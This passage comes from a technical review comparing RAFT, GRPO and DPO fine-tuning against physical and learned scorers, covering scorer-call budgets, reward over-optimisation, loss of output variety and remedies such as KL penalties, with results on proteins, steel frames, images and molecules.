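The weighting, which nearly ignores pairs with a small energy gap and levels off for very large gaps, improved on standard DPO by 9.2 points. The choice of rejected sequences mattered more. Replacing the hard negatives with random ones lowered performance by 16.3 points, leaving the weighted loss worse than standard DPO with hard negatives. A developer with a physical scorer should therefore choose which pairs to build before deciding how to weight them.

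These results have a weaker check than those of Wang and colleagues because predictor confidence and Rosetta energy, which were used to label the pairs, are also the two measures in the table. Some of the gain may therefore reflect a better fit to those tools. Meng compares the weighting with standard DPO, PPO and other preference losses, but not with RAFT or GRPO. A comparison with GRPO would be informative because GRPO already gives more weight to larger gaps within a group.

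### When the learning rate decides the winner

*OraclePhys* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how much the training settings can distort a comparison. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model received a written description of a multi-storey steel frame and had to rank the storeys by how far each would shift sideways, relative to the one below, under a load such as an earthquake. A finite-element program, which divides the frame into small parts and solves for their movements, supplied the correct ranking. The training frames had 3 or 4 storeys and the test frames had 5 or 6.

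All the runs below started from the same model, which had already learned the task on simpler frames, and used the same set of harder frames for training. The supervised runs trained the model to imitate the solver's rankings. GRPO sampled 16 rankings per frame and rewarded each one based on how well it correlated with the correct ranking and whether it put the right storey first.

With each method's usual settings, supervised training was far ahead. Accuracy in naming the storey that shifts most rose from 62.2% to 71.6% on 1,800 new questions, while GRPO reached only 62.9%. But the supervised run used a learning rate 100 times as high and saw many more training examples. Li and colleagues then gave both methods 600 updates with two frames each and varied the learning rate:

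| Learning rate | Supervised (%) | GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 63.7 | 62.9 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.6 | 64.0 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 67.2 | 57.1 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 66.2 | 43.4 |

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the gap shrinks from 8.7 points to 2.6. The team attributes 5.0 points of the original gap to the larger supervised recipe and 1.1 to GRPO's low learning rate, so these settings account for about 70% of it. The remaining 2.6 points don't isolate the effect of the update rule, because the supervised runs trained on complete correct answers while GRPO received only scores.

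The methods still performed differently with matched settings. GRPO worked only in a narrow range of learning rates and fell below its starting accuracy at the two highest, where its output sometimes ran on to the length limit. It also forgot more at 10⁻⁵, where its accuracy on the simpler frames fell from 88.7% to 72.0%, while supervised training kept 88.0%. The KL penalty in these GRPO runs may have contributed to the forgetting, because it pulled the policy towards the original Qwen model, which had not been trained on frames. However, the penalty was small, and each matched result comes from a single run.

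Li and colleagues also tried a method close to RAFT. They sampled 50 answers per frame, kept the best one if its reward was at least 0.9, and trained on it with the full supervised recipe. This reached 71.0%, almost the same as training on the solver's own answers, so the model's best samples were about as useful as correct answers. It beat GRPO at its usual settings by 8.1 points, whereas GRPO did better in the protein experiment. They didn't run the RAFT-style method with matched settings, so this lead could shrink in the same way. They also didn't test DPO.

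In the protein experiment, RAFT's learning rate was 30 times GRPO's. On steel frames, a tenfold change in learning rate noticeably altered GRPO's result, and a further threefold change reversed the gain. GRPO's lead of one or two points over RAFT on proteins is therefore small compared with the effect the learning rate alone could have.

In the frame task, unlike most design tasks, the solver can produce the correct answer, and one solution is enough to grade any number of rankings for the same frame. A protein simulation can rate a design but can't produce the best one, and each new design needs its own calculation. With such a scorer, supervised training on correct answers isn't possible, so the model has to learn from scored samples.

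Reducing a simulation's detailed results to one number may discard useful information. In another part of the study, Li and colleagues trained the same model on identical descriptions with different labels. They added two worked examples to each test question to make the answer formats comparable. The model's accuracy at naming the storey that shifts most was 74% after training on full rankings, 50% after training on the largest shift alone, and 32% after training on whether the frame passed a safety limit, compared with 30% for the untrained model. The labels were used for supervised training, not as rewards, but the results suggest that a reward for the whole pattern of movement could teach more than a reward for passing.

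### Spending a fixed number of calls

If scorer calls are limited, a team also has to decide whether to fine-tune at all. It could instead use the calls to pick the best of many samples from the original model, or to search for better ones. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (Kalisz, Simons and colleagues, 2026) compares these options using Boltz-2, a diffusion model that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. Each method could make up to N scorer calls and had to return a batch of N/10 structures. The main test used calmodulin, a protein of 144 amino acids, and scored each predicted structure by its TM-score against the known one.

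The simplest method scores N samples and returns the best K. Feynman–Kac steering scores unfinished structures during denoising, copies the promising ones and drops the rest. O3 searches among the starting noises. It uses up to half of its scorer calls on random samples and keeps the starting noises that produced the best few. It then generates new structures by mixing these noises in different proportions, choosing each mixture with a statistical model of the scores so far.

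DPO was the only method that changed the network's weights. It used Diffusion-DPO's approximation, pairing structures that scored above the median with structures that scored below it. The online version sampled new structures in each pass and reset the reference model to the current policy.

| Mean TM-score of the returned batch | At 100 calls or fewer | At 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Best K of N | about 0.60 | about 0.60 |
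| Feynman–Kac steering | no better than best K of N | about 0.73 |
| Online DPO | below best K of N | 0.71 |
| O3 | above best K of N | about 0.81 |

The average score for best K of N stays level because the team always keeps the top tenth of its samples, however many it draws. Keeping only the best 10 of 1,000 would give a higher average. The DPO score differs in meaning from the others because DPO uses its scorer calls for training. If the returned structures are new samples from the trained model, they are unfiltered. Their average of 0.71 would then exceed that of the untrained model's top tenth, which is a large shift to get from 1,000 calls.

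Offline DPO didn't achieve this. It stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at 100, 500 and 1,000 calls, even though each run at 1,000 calls trained for 22 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for the online version. Training longer on the same pairs didn't make up for the lack of new samples. However, the versions also differ in the reset of the reference model, as in the mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, so new samples may not explain the whole gap.

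O3's lead needs some qualification. Henry Moss, who co-wrote the paper, also helped develop O3. The team varied O3's settings with the budget and tested settings on the same protein, using scorer calls that the budgets don't count. A team that could make only a few scorer calls couldn't test settings this way.

O3 also makes most of its calls one after another. At N = 1,000, it scored 400 structures at the start and then ran 598 rounds with one call each. At ten minutes per call, those rounds would take about 100 hours, while best K of N could score all its structures at once.

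The results were less clear for a second protein, an enzyme complex with six times as many atoms. The scorer was MolProbity, which checks a structure for physical faults such as overlapping atoms and doesn't require the correct structure for comparison. O3 had the highest average at all but the smallest budget, and DPO again did badly with few calls and improved with more. But the differences were small and the error bars often overlapped. Feynman–Kac steering was the weakest method, because unfinished structures are too noisy to check for fine detail. When only the best structure in each batch counted, simple selection beat every other method at the larger budgets.

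### When fine-tuning repays its calls

Fine-tuning needs scorer calls only during training, while selection and search need new calls for every batch. In the calmodulin test, best K of N used ten calls for each structure it returned. It needed 1,000 calls for 100 structures, as many as the DPO run, and would need 100,000 for 10,000 structures, which the trained model could generate without further calls. For only ten structures, selection needs fewer calls and gave better results. Kalisz and colleagues likewise recommend O3 for small budgets and DPO for budgets large enough to support training.

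Few people need thousands of predictions for a single protein, so fine-tuning is most useful if the improvement carries over to new prompts. The Boltz-2 study didn't test this, since it trained and evaluated on the same protein. Wang and colleagues did, and their trained models produced better designs for new backbones without calling the scorer on those backbones.

If training takes F scorer calls and the alternative is to pick the best of n samples for each prompt, fine-tuning uses fewer scorer calls in total after F/n prompts. For a GRPO run with 491,520 calls, as in the earlier example, and best-of-16 selection, that point comes after 30,720 prompts. This assumes that one sample from the trained model is as good as the best of 16 from the original, which is often optimistic. In the dialogue experiments of Dong and colleagues, RAFT with K = 8 never reached the reward of best-of-8 selection.

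For a team with only a few target shapes, selection may be the better choice for proteins too. By the timings in Wang and colleagues' paper, scoring 64 designs for a short backbone with both training rewards would take under three minutes, while a complete training run takes up to three days on eight GPUs. Their comparison doesn't include the best of 64 designs from the model before GRPO training, so it is unclear how much of GRPO's gain selection would have achieved.

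Selection can also follow fine-tuning. In the calmodulin test at 1,000 calls, the best structure in online DPO's batch scored 0.78, and the batch average was 0.71. A team that can make a few scorer calls for each new problem can use them to choose among the fine-tuned model's outputs. If it can't make any, because a user is waiting or each call is a laboratory experiment, only fine-tuning can still use earlier scores.

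## Exploiting the scorer and losing variety

RAFT, GRPO and DPO all make highly rated outputs more likely, including outputs that the scorer overrates. As training goes on, this can lead to reward over-optimisation. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The outputs also tend to become more alike, which can happen even with a perfect scorer.

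### How selection finds the scorer's errors

Suppose a score is the true quality of an output plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest-scoring of 4 outputs then scores about 0.15 above the average output, but only half of that difference is higher quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that quality's share of the difference is its variance divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. This share doesn't depend on K, the number of outputs sampled, so quality and the overestimate both keep rising as K grows.

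Rare, large errors do more damage. Suppose the scorer is exactly right about 99% of outputs. The other 1% are 0.3 worse than average but contain a trick that adds 1 to their score. The table shows the winner's average score and true quality, relative to an ordinary output.

| K | Score, random errors | Quality, random errors | Score, rare trick | Quality, rare trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
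| 16 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 64 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.46 | −0.02 |
| 256 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.67 | −0.26 |

The trick appears in only 4% of groups of four but in 47% of groups of 64, and when it appears in a group of 64, it almost always gets the highest score. Repeated rounds have the same effect as larger groups. Three perfect rounds of RAFT at K = 4 are equivalent to best-of-64, so they would take this policy past its peak.

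### Early measurements in language models

Gao and colleagues measured this effect without paying for human judgments. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people, and smaller scorers learned from its choices between pairs of replies. The team then optimised against the small scorers, using either best-of-n selection or PPO, and tracked what the large model thought of the results. Its rating rose at first and then fell. Two formulas fit the curves:

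best-of-n: gain = √KL · ( a − b · √KL )

PPO: gain = √KL · ( a − b · log √KL )

The constants a and b depend on the method and the scorer. The policy's gain falls to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence under the first formula, and at about 7.4 times under the second. The team fitted the best-of-n formula to data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

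Larger scorers gave higher peaks and slower declines. PPO moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n for the same improvement, so equal KL divergence does not mean equal exploitation of the scorer. At equal scores, the two methods looked more alike, and PPO eventually reached a higher peak.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate scorer during training. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a variant with a hinge loss, to train models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts, with offline human preferences and seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with those in the dataset. With a weak KL constraint, most runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated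 almost immediately. IPO generally stayed closer to the reference model, and in the largest model it showed little or no over-optimisation.

A scorer's training data limits how far a policy can usefully move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study a model with normally distributed quality and prove that

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( KL, log( 1 + 2qM ) ) )

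where σ is the standard deviation of quality, M is the number of comparisons and q is the fraction of possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. With 10,000 comparisons and q = 1%, the bound stops rising at 5.3 nats. RAFT at K = 4 would pass that point in its fifth round if every round worked perfectly. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling on the gain by only about 20%.

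To test the predicted growth, the researchers trained scorers of up to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The peak gain grew roughly with √log M. For the smallest scorer, log M fitted almost as well, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model, so the results exclude any errors that policy training adds.

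### Image, video and molecule generators

Ping and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained FLUX2, an image model with 9 billion parameters, only on GenEval2, a test of whether images contain what the prompt asks for. They also monitored PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP, which were not used in training. On unfamiliar prompts, these scores rose and then fell under every method. They fell less under Flow-DPPO, which limits updates by their exact KL divergence, than under methods with ratio clipping.

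Passaro and colleagues compared methods at equal reward, so no method looks safe merely because it has learned less. They trained SD3.5-M to a GenEval score of 0.95 and generated 64 images per prompt. Variety in the table is the average distance between those images, as measured by DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgments of visual similarity. Drift is a statistical distance from the images the model generated before fine-tuning.

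| | Variety | Drift | Training speed relative to Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.302 | | |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.155 | 114 | 1 |
| Reward Score Matching (at 0.94) | 0.142 | 133 | 6 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.109 | 144 | 24 |
| AWM | 0.095 | 159 | 8 |
| RAM, KL weight 3 | 0.184 | 113 | 44 |

Flow-GRPO lost about half of the model's variety, and AWM lost more than two thirds. RAM, which like AWM weights the denoising loss by each image's advantage, was the fastest method and kept the most variety, so faster training doesn't have to reduce it. Regularisation and other settings probably explain much of the difference between methods. The results for the first four methods also come from single checkpoints, while RAM's are averages over three runs.

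There is less evidence on video. Adding a movement measure helped in the Wan2.1 experiments, which suggests that the learned scorers left out part of what makes a good video, but those experiments didn't track quality over a long training run.

The shift can be large in molecule generators. In *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a diffusion model called CoMole to generate molecules with requested properties. Learned predictors supplied the rewards and graded the results. In the next table, similarity measures how closely the molecular fragments in the generated set match those in a reference set, and a larger distance means a less typical set of molecules.

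| | Drug tasks, before | Drug tasks, after | Gas-permeability polymers, before | Gas-permeability polymers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | 95.0% correct | 100% correct | error 0.70 | error 0.43 |
| Similarity | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Distance | 7.6 | 17.7 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Diversity | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The main goal in the drug task is to generate molecules that block BACE, an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease. A perfect score from the predictor that supplied the reward is weak evidence that the molecules work, especially since they now differ so much from known ones. The polymer model improved with hardly any drift, so large drift isn't inevitable.

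### How each method is exposed

In the rare-trick example with K = 64, the trick appears in 1% of samples but in 47% of the outputs that RAFT keeps, and RAFT gives each of them full weight. Someone reading the selected data would soon notice an obvious trick, like the emoji in Dong and colleagues' experiment, but would not recognize a protein sequence that fools a structure predictor.

GRPO spreads its weight more widely. In a group of 64 where one output exploits the scorer, that output gets about a quarter of the total upward push. But GRPO scores new samples at every step, so as the exploit becomes more common, later updates continue to reinforce it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also magnifies scoring errors when the scores are nearly equal. Scoring new samples does have a benefit, because if the policy drifts towards outputs that the scorer correctly rates as bad, the next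 update pushes them down.

Offline DPO gets no such correction. If it pairs the best and worst of 64 outputs, the trick is the preferred output in 47% of pairs, the same share as in RAFT's data. The scorer can neither reward new tricks that appear later nor penalise new failures. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible outputs, A, B and C. If one person prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, a policy that splits its probability between A and B has the same low DPO loss as one that always produces C, which nobody judged.

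A scorer's labels wouldn't conflict in this way, but consistent labels don't remove the problem. In a small artificial task with only one preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair, which is the likelihood displacement described earlier. A model can still improve while the preferred output's probability falls somewhat. In the summary experiments, win rates first rose as that probability fell, and declined only later.

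Only some of these differences have direct experimental support. Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with PPO, and Dong and colleagues found that weak scorers misled both RAFT and PPO. Neither study included GRPO or DPO, and the summary experiments compared DPO only with similar losses. None of these studies trained RAFT, GRPO and DPO on the same flawed scorer and tracked true quality at equal KL divergence. Ranking the three by their exposure to scorer errors would therefore be guesswork based on how the methods are designed.

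### Why outputs become more alike

Suppose a policy gives one correct answer a probability of 40%, another correct answer 10% and wrong answers the remaining 50%. The first correct answer appears four times as often in fresh samples, so on average it gets four times the upward push. In a simple model with a separate parameter for each answer, one step of RAFT, GRPO or online DPO therefore widens the probability gap between the two equally good answers. Chance adds to the imbalance, since a group of four samples contains the rarer answer only 34% of the time. With graded scores, all three methods also favour a slightly better output over a good one.

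One measure of lost variety is entropy, which fell faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO in the mathematics experiments. Entropy can miss repeated ideas, because it can stay high when a policy phrases the same idea in many ways. Distances between finished outputs, such as DreamSim's, detect such repetition better but depend on the network that computes them.

For problems with an exact checker, a common measure is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set on a single attempt. With 64 attempts per problem, it would solve about 96% of them. If training raised that chance to 100% for half of the problems and lowered it to zero for the rest, single-attempt accuracy would rise from 5% to 50%, but success within 64 attempts would fall from 96% to 50%.

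The update rule can affect variety even when the scorer and starting model are the same. In one polymer experiment, Zhu and colleagues replaced PPO with another policy-gradient update, GDPO, and left everything else unchanged. Diversity fell from 0.86 to 0.77, and the error in the requested properties rose from 0.43 to 0.59. GDPO may have done worse on both measures because the team hadn't tuned the other settings for it.

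### Common and rare reasoning paths

Bu and colleagues (2026) analyse the loss of variety by modelling reasoning as a Markov chain, in which each step depends only on the current state. A path is common if all its steps are likely and rare if at least one is unlikely. For example, comparing digits from left to right may show which of two decimals is larger, but comparing two sums requires arithmetic. Both methods are valid for this type of question, but only arithmetic, the rarer method, solves some instances.

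The paper proves that REINFORCE, RAFT, PPO and GRPO without a KL penalty can reduce the probability of every rare but valid path to almost zero. When a common path and a rare path share a state, the common next step leads to a correct answer on more instances, so it has a higher advantage. It also starts out more likely, and each update widens the gap in probability. For RAFT, the proof uses the unusual gradient mentioned earlier, which further discourages unlikely steps, so the result applies less directly to ordinary RAFT.

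A small simulation with two tasks illustrates the effect. Training used only the first task, and the table shows the percentage of generated paths of each kind.

| | Common valid paths | Rare valid paths | Invalid paths | Valid paths on the second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.7 | 8.1 | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| REINFORCE | 94.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| RAFT | 95.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 91.8 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
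| Rejecting paths that are already likely | 49.6 | 17.4 | 33.0 | 32.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 46.5 | 16.3 | 37.3 | 55.9 |

Both remedies preserved rare paths and the second task, but they nearly halved the estimated success rate of a single attempt at the first task. Based on how often each path solves an instance, an attempt would succeed about 68 to 70% of the time after REINFORCE, RAFT or PPO, and 36 to 38% with either remedy. The simulation has no GRPO run without a KL penalty, so it can't separate GRPO's effect from the penalty's. Neither the theorem nor the simulation includes DPO.

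The danger is probably smaller for real language models than in this model. The model's policy receives only the type of question, not the particular instance, so it maximises average accuracy by always using the common path. A language model receives the whole problem and can learn when to use the rarer method. Bu and colleagues also caution against applying their results directly to large models.

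### What the remedies cost

A KL penalty discourages both exploiting the scorer and losing variety, and its exact solution preserves the original model's relative odds among outputs with equal scores. Gao and colleagues found that, with PPO, the penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved from the original model but did not improve true quality at a given distance. They warn that this finding may depend on their settings. In the protein experiment, by contrast, the penalty clearly improved results on new backbones.

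On images, Passaro and colleagues found that RAM's KL weight was useful only within a limited range. Raising the weight from 1 to 3 increased variety from 0.163 to 0.184, but at 4 the model no longer reached the target reward. In a text-rendering task, raising the weight from 2 to 5 increased variety from 0.128 to 0.192 and doubled the training time.

Stopping early saves compute, but the developer has to know when to stop. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between DPO's training loss and summary quality. Among models of the same size, summary quality was no better predicted by how often the policy's implied rewards ordered preference pairs correctly. A developer therefore needs to save several checkpoints, starting well before the end of the first pass through the data, and judge their outputs separately.

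The usual KL penalty for flow models acts on the predicted velocities, so it can penalise a change in the denoising path even if the finished images stay the same. Passaro and colleagues add a bonus based on the images themselves. One version is

bonus = average distance to the group's other images − average distance to the reference model's images

The first term rewards images that differ from the rest of the group, and the second penalises moving away from what the model produced before fine-tuning. The trainer adds the bonus to each image's advantage, so the method needs no gradient from the scorer. It can measure distances in the image model's internal representation and needs only eight reference images per prompt. Of two other versions, one uses a statistical distance between sets of image features, and the other rewards only variety, as measured by DreamSim.

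At a GenEval score of 0.96, these versions had a variety of 0.193 to 0.225, compared with 0.174 for the only KL setting that reached that score. Drift was also lower, at 111 to 114 compared with 120. Each training step took 3 to 9% longer, and the total time to reach the target could increase by more. On text rendering, the version based on image features took about 2.7 times as long to reach the target as RAM with its weakest tested KL penalty. The version that rewards DreamSim variety had the highest variety, although the evaluation used a part of DreamSim that no version had trained on.

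Averaging the scores from several scorers can help, but only if the scorers make different mistakes. If a second scorer doesn't reward the trick, averaging the two scores cuts the trick's bonus from 1 to 0.5. An output that uses the trick then scores 0.2 above an ordinary one, which is too little to get the top score in most groups of 64 but still enough in most groups of four.

Ping and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on several rewards with equal weights. On unfamiliar prompts, PickScore rose from 20.0 to 22.1 with Flow-GRPO and to 22.6 with Flow-DPPO. But KL divergence from the starting model was about 60% higher than in single-reward training for Flow-GRPO, and more than twice as high for Flow-DPPO. Using more scorers also takes more computation for every output.

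A scorer kept out of training can reveal over-optimisation if it doesn't share the training scorer's errors. Zhu and colleagues rescored CoMole's molecules with three kinds of predictor, and CoMole ranked first under all of them. However, all three were trained on the same data, so they may share errors, and a ranking doesn't show how much of the improvement remains under a different predictor. A separate scorer that rates one output at a time can't detect a loss of variety. If an image model produced nearly the same excellent picture for every random seed, each picture would still get a high rating, so the evaluation also has to compare several outputs for the same prompt.
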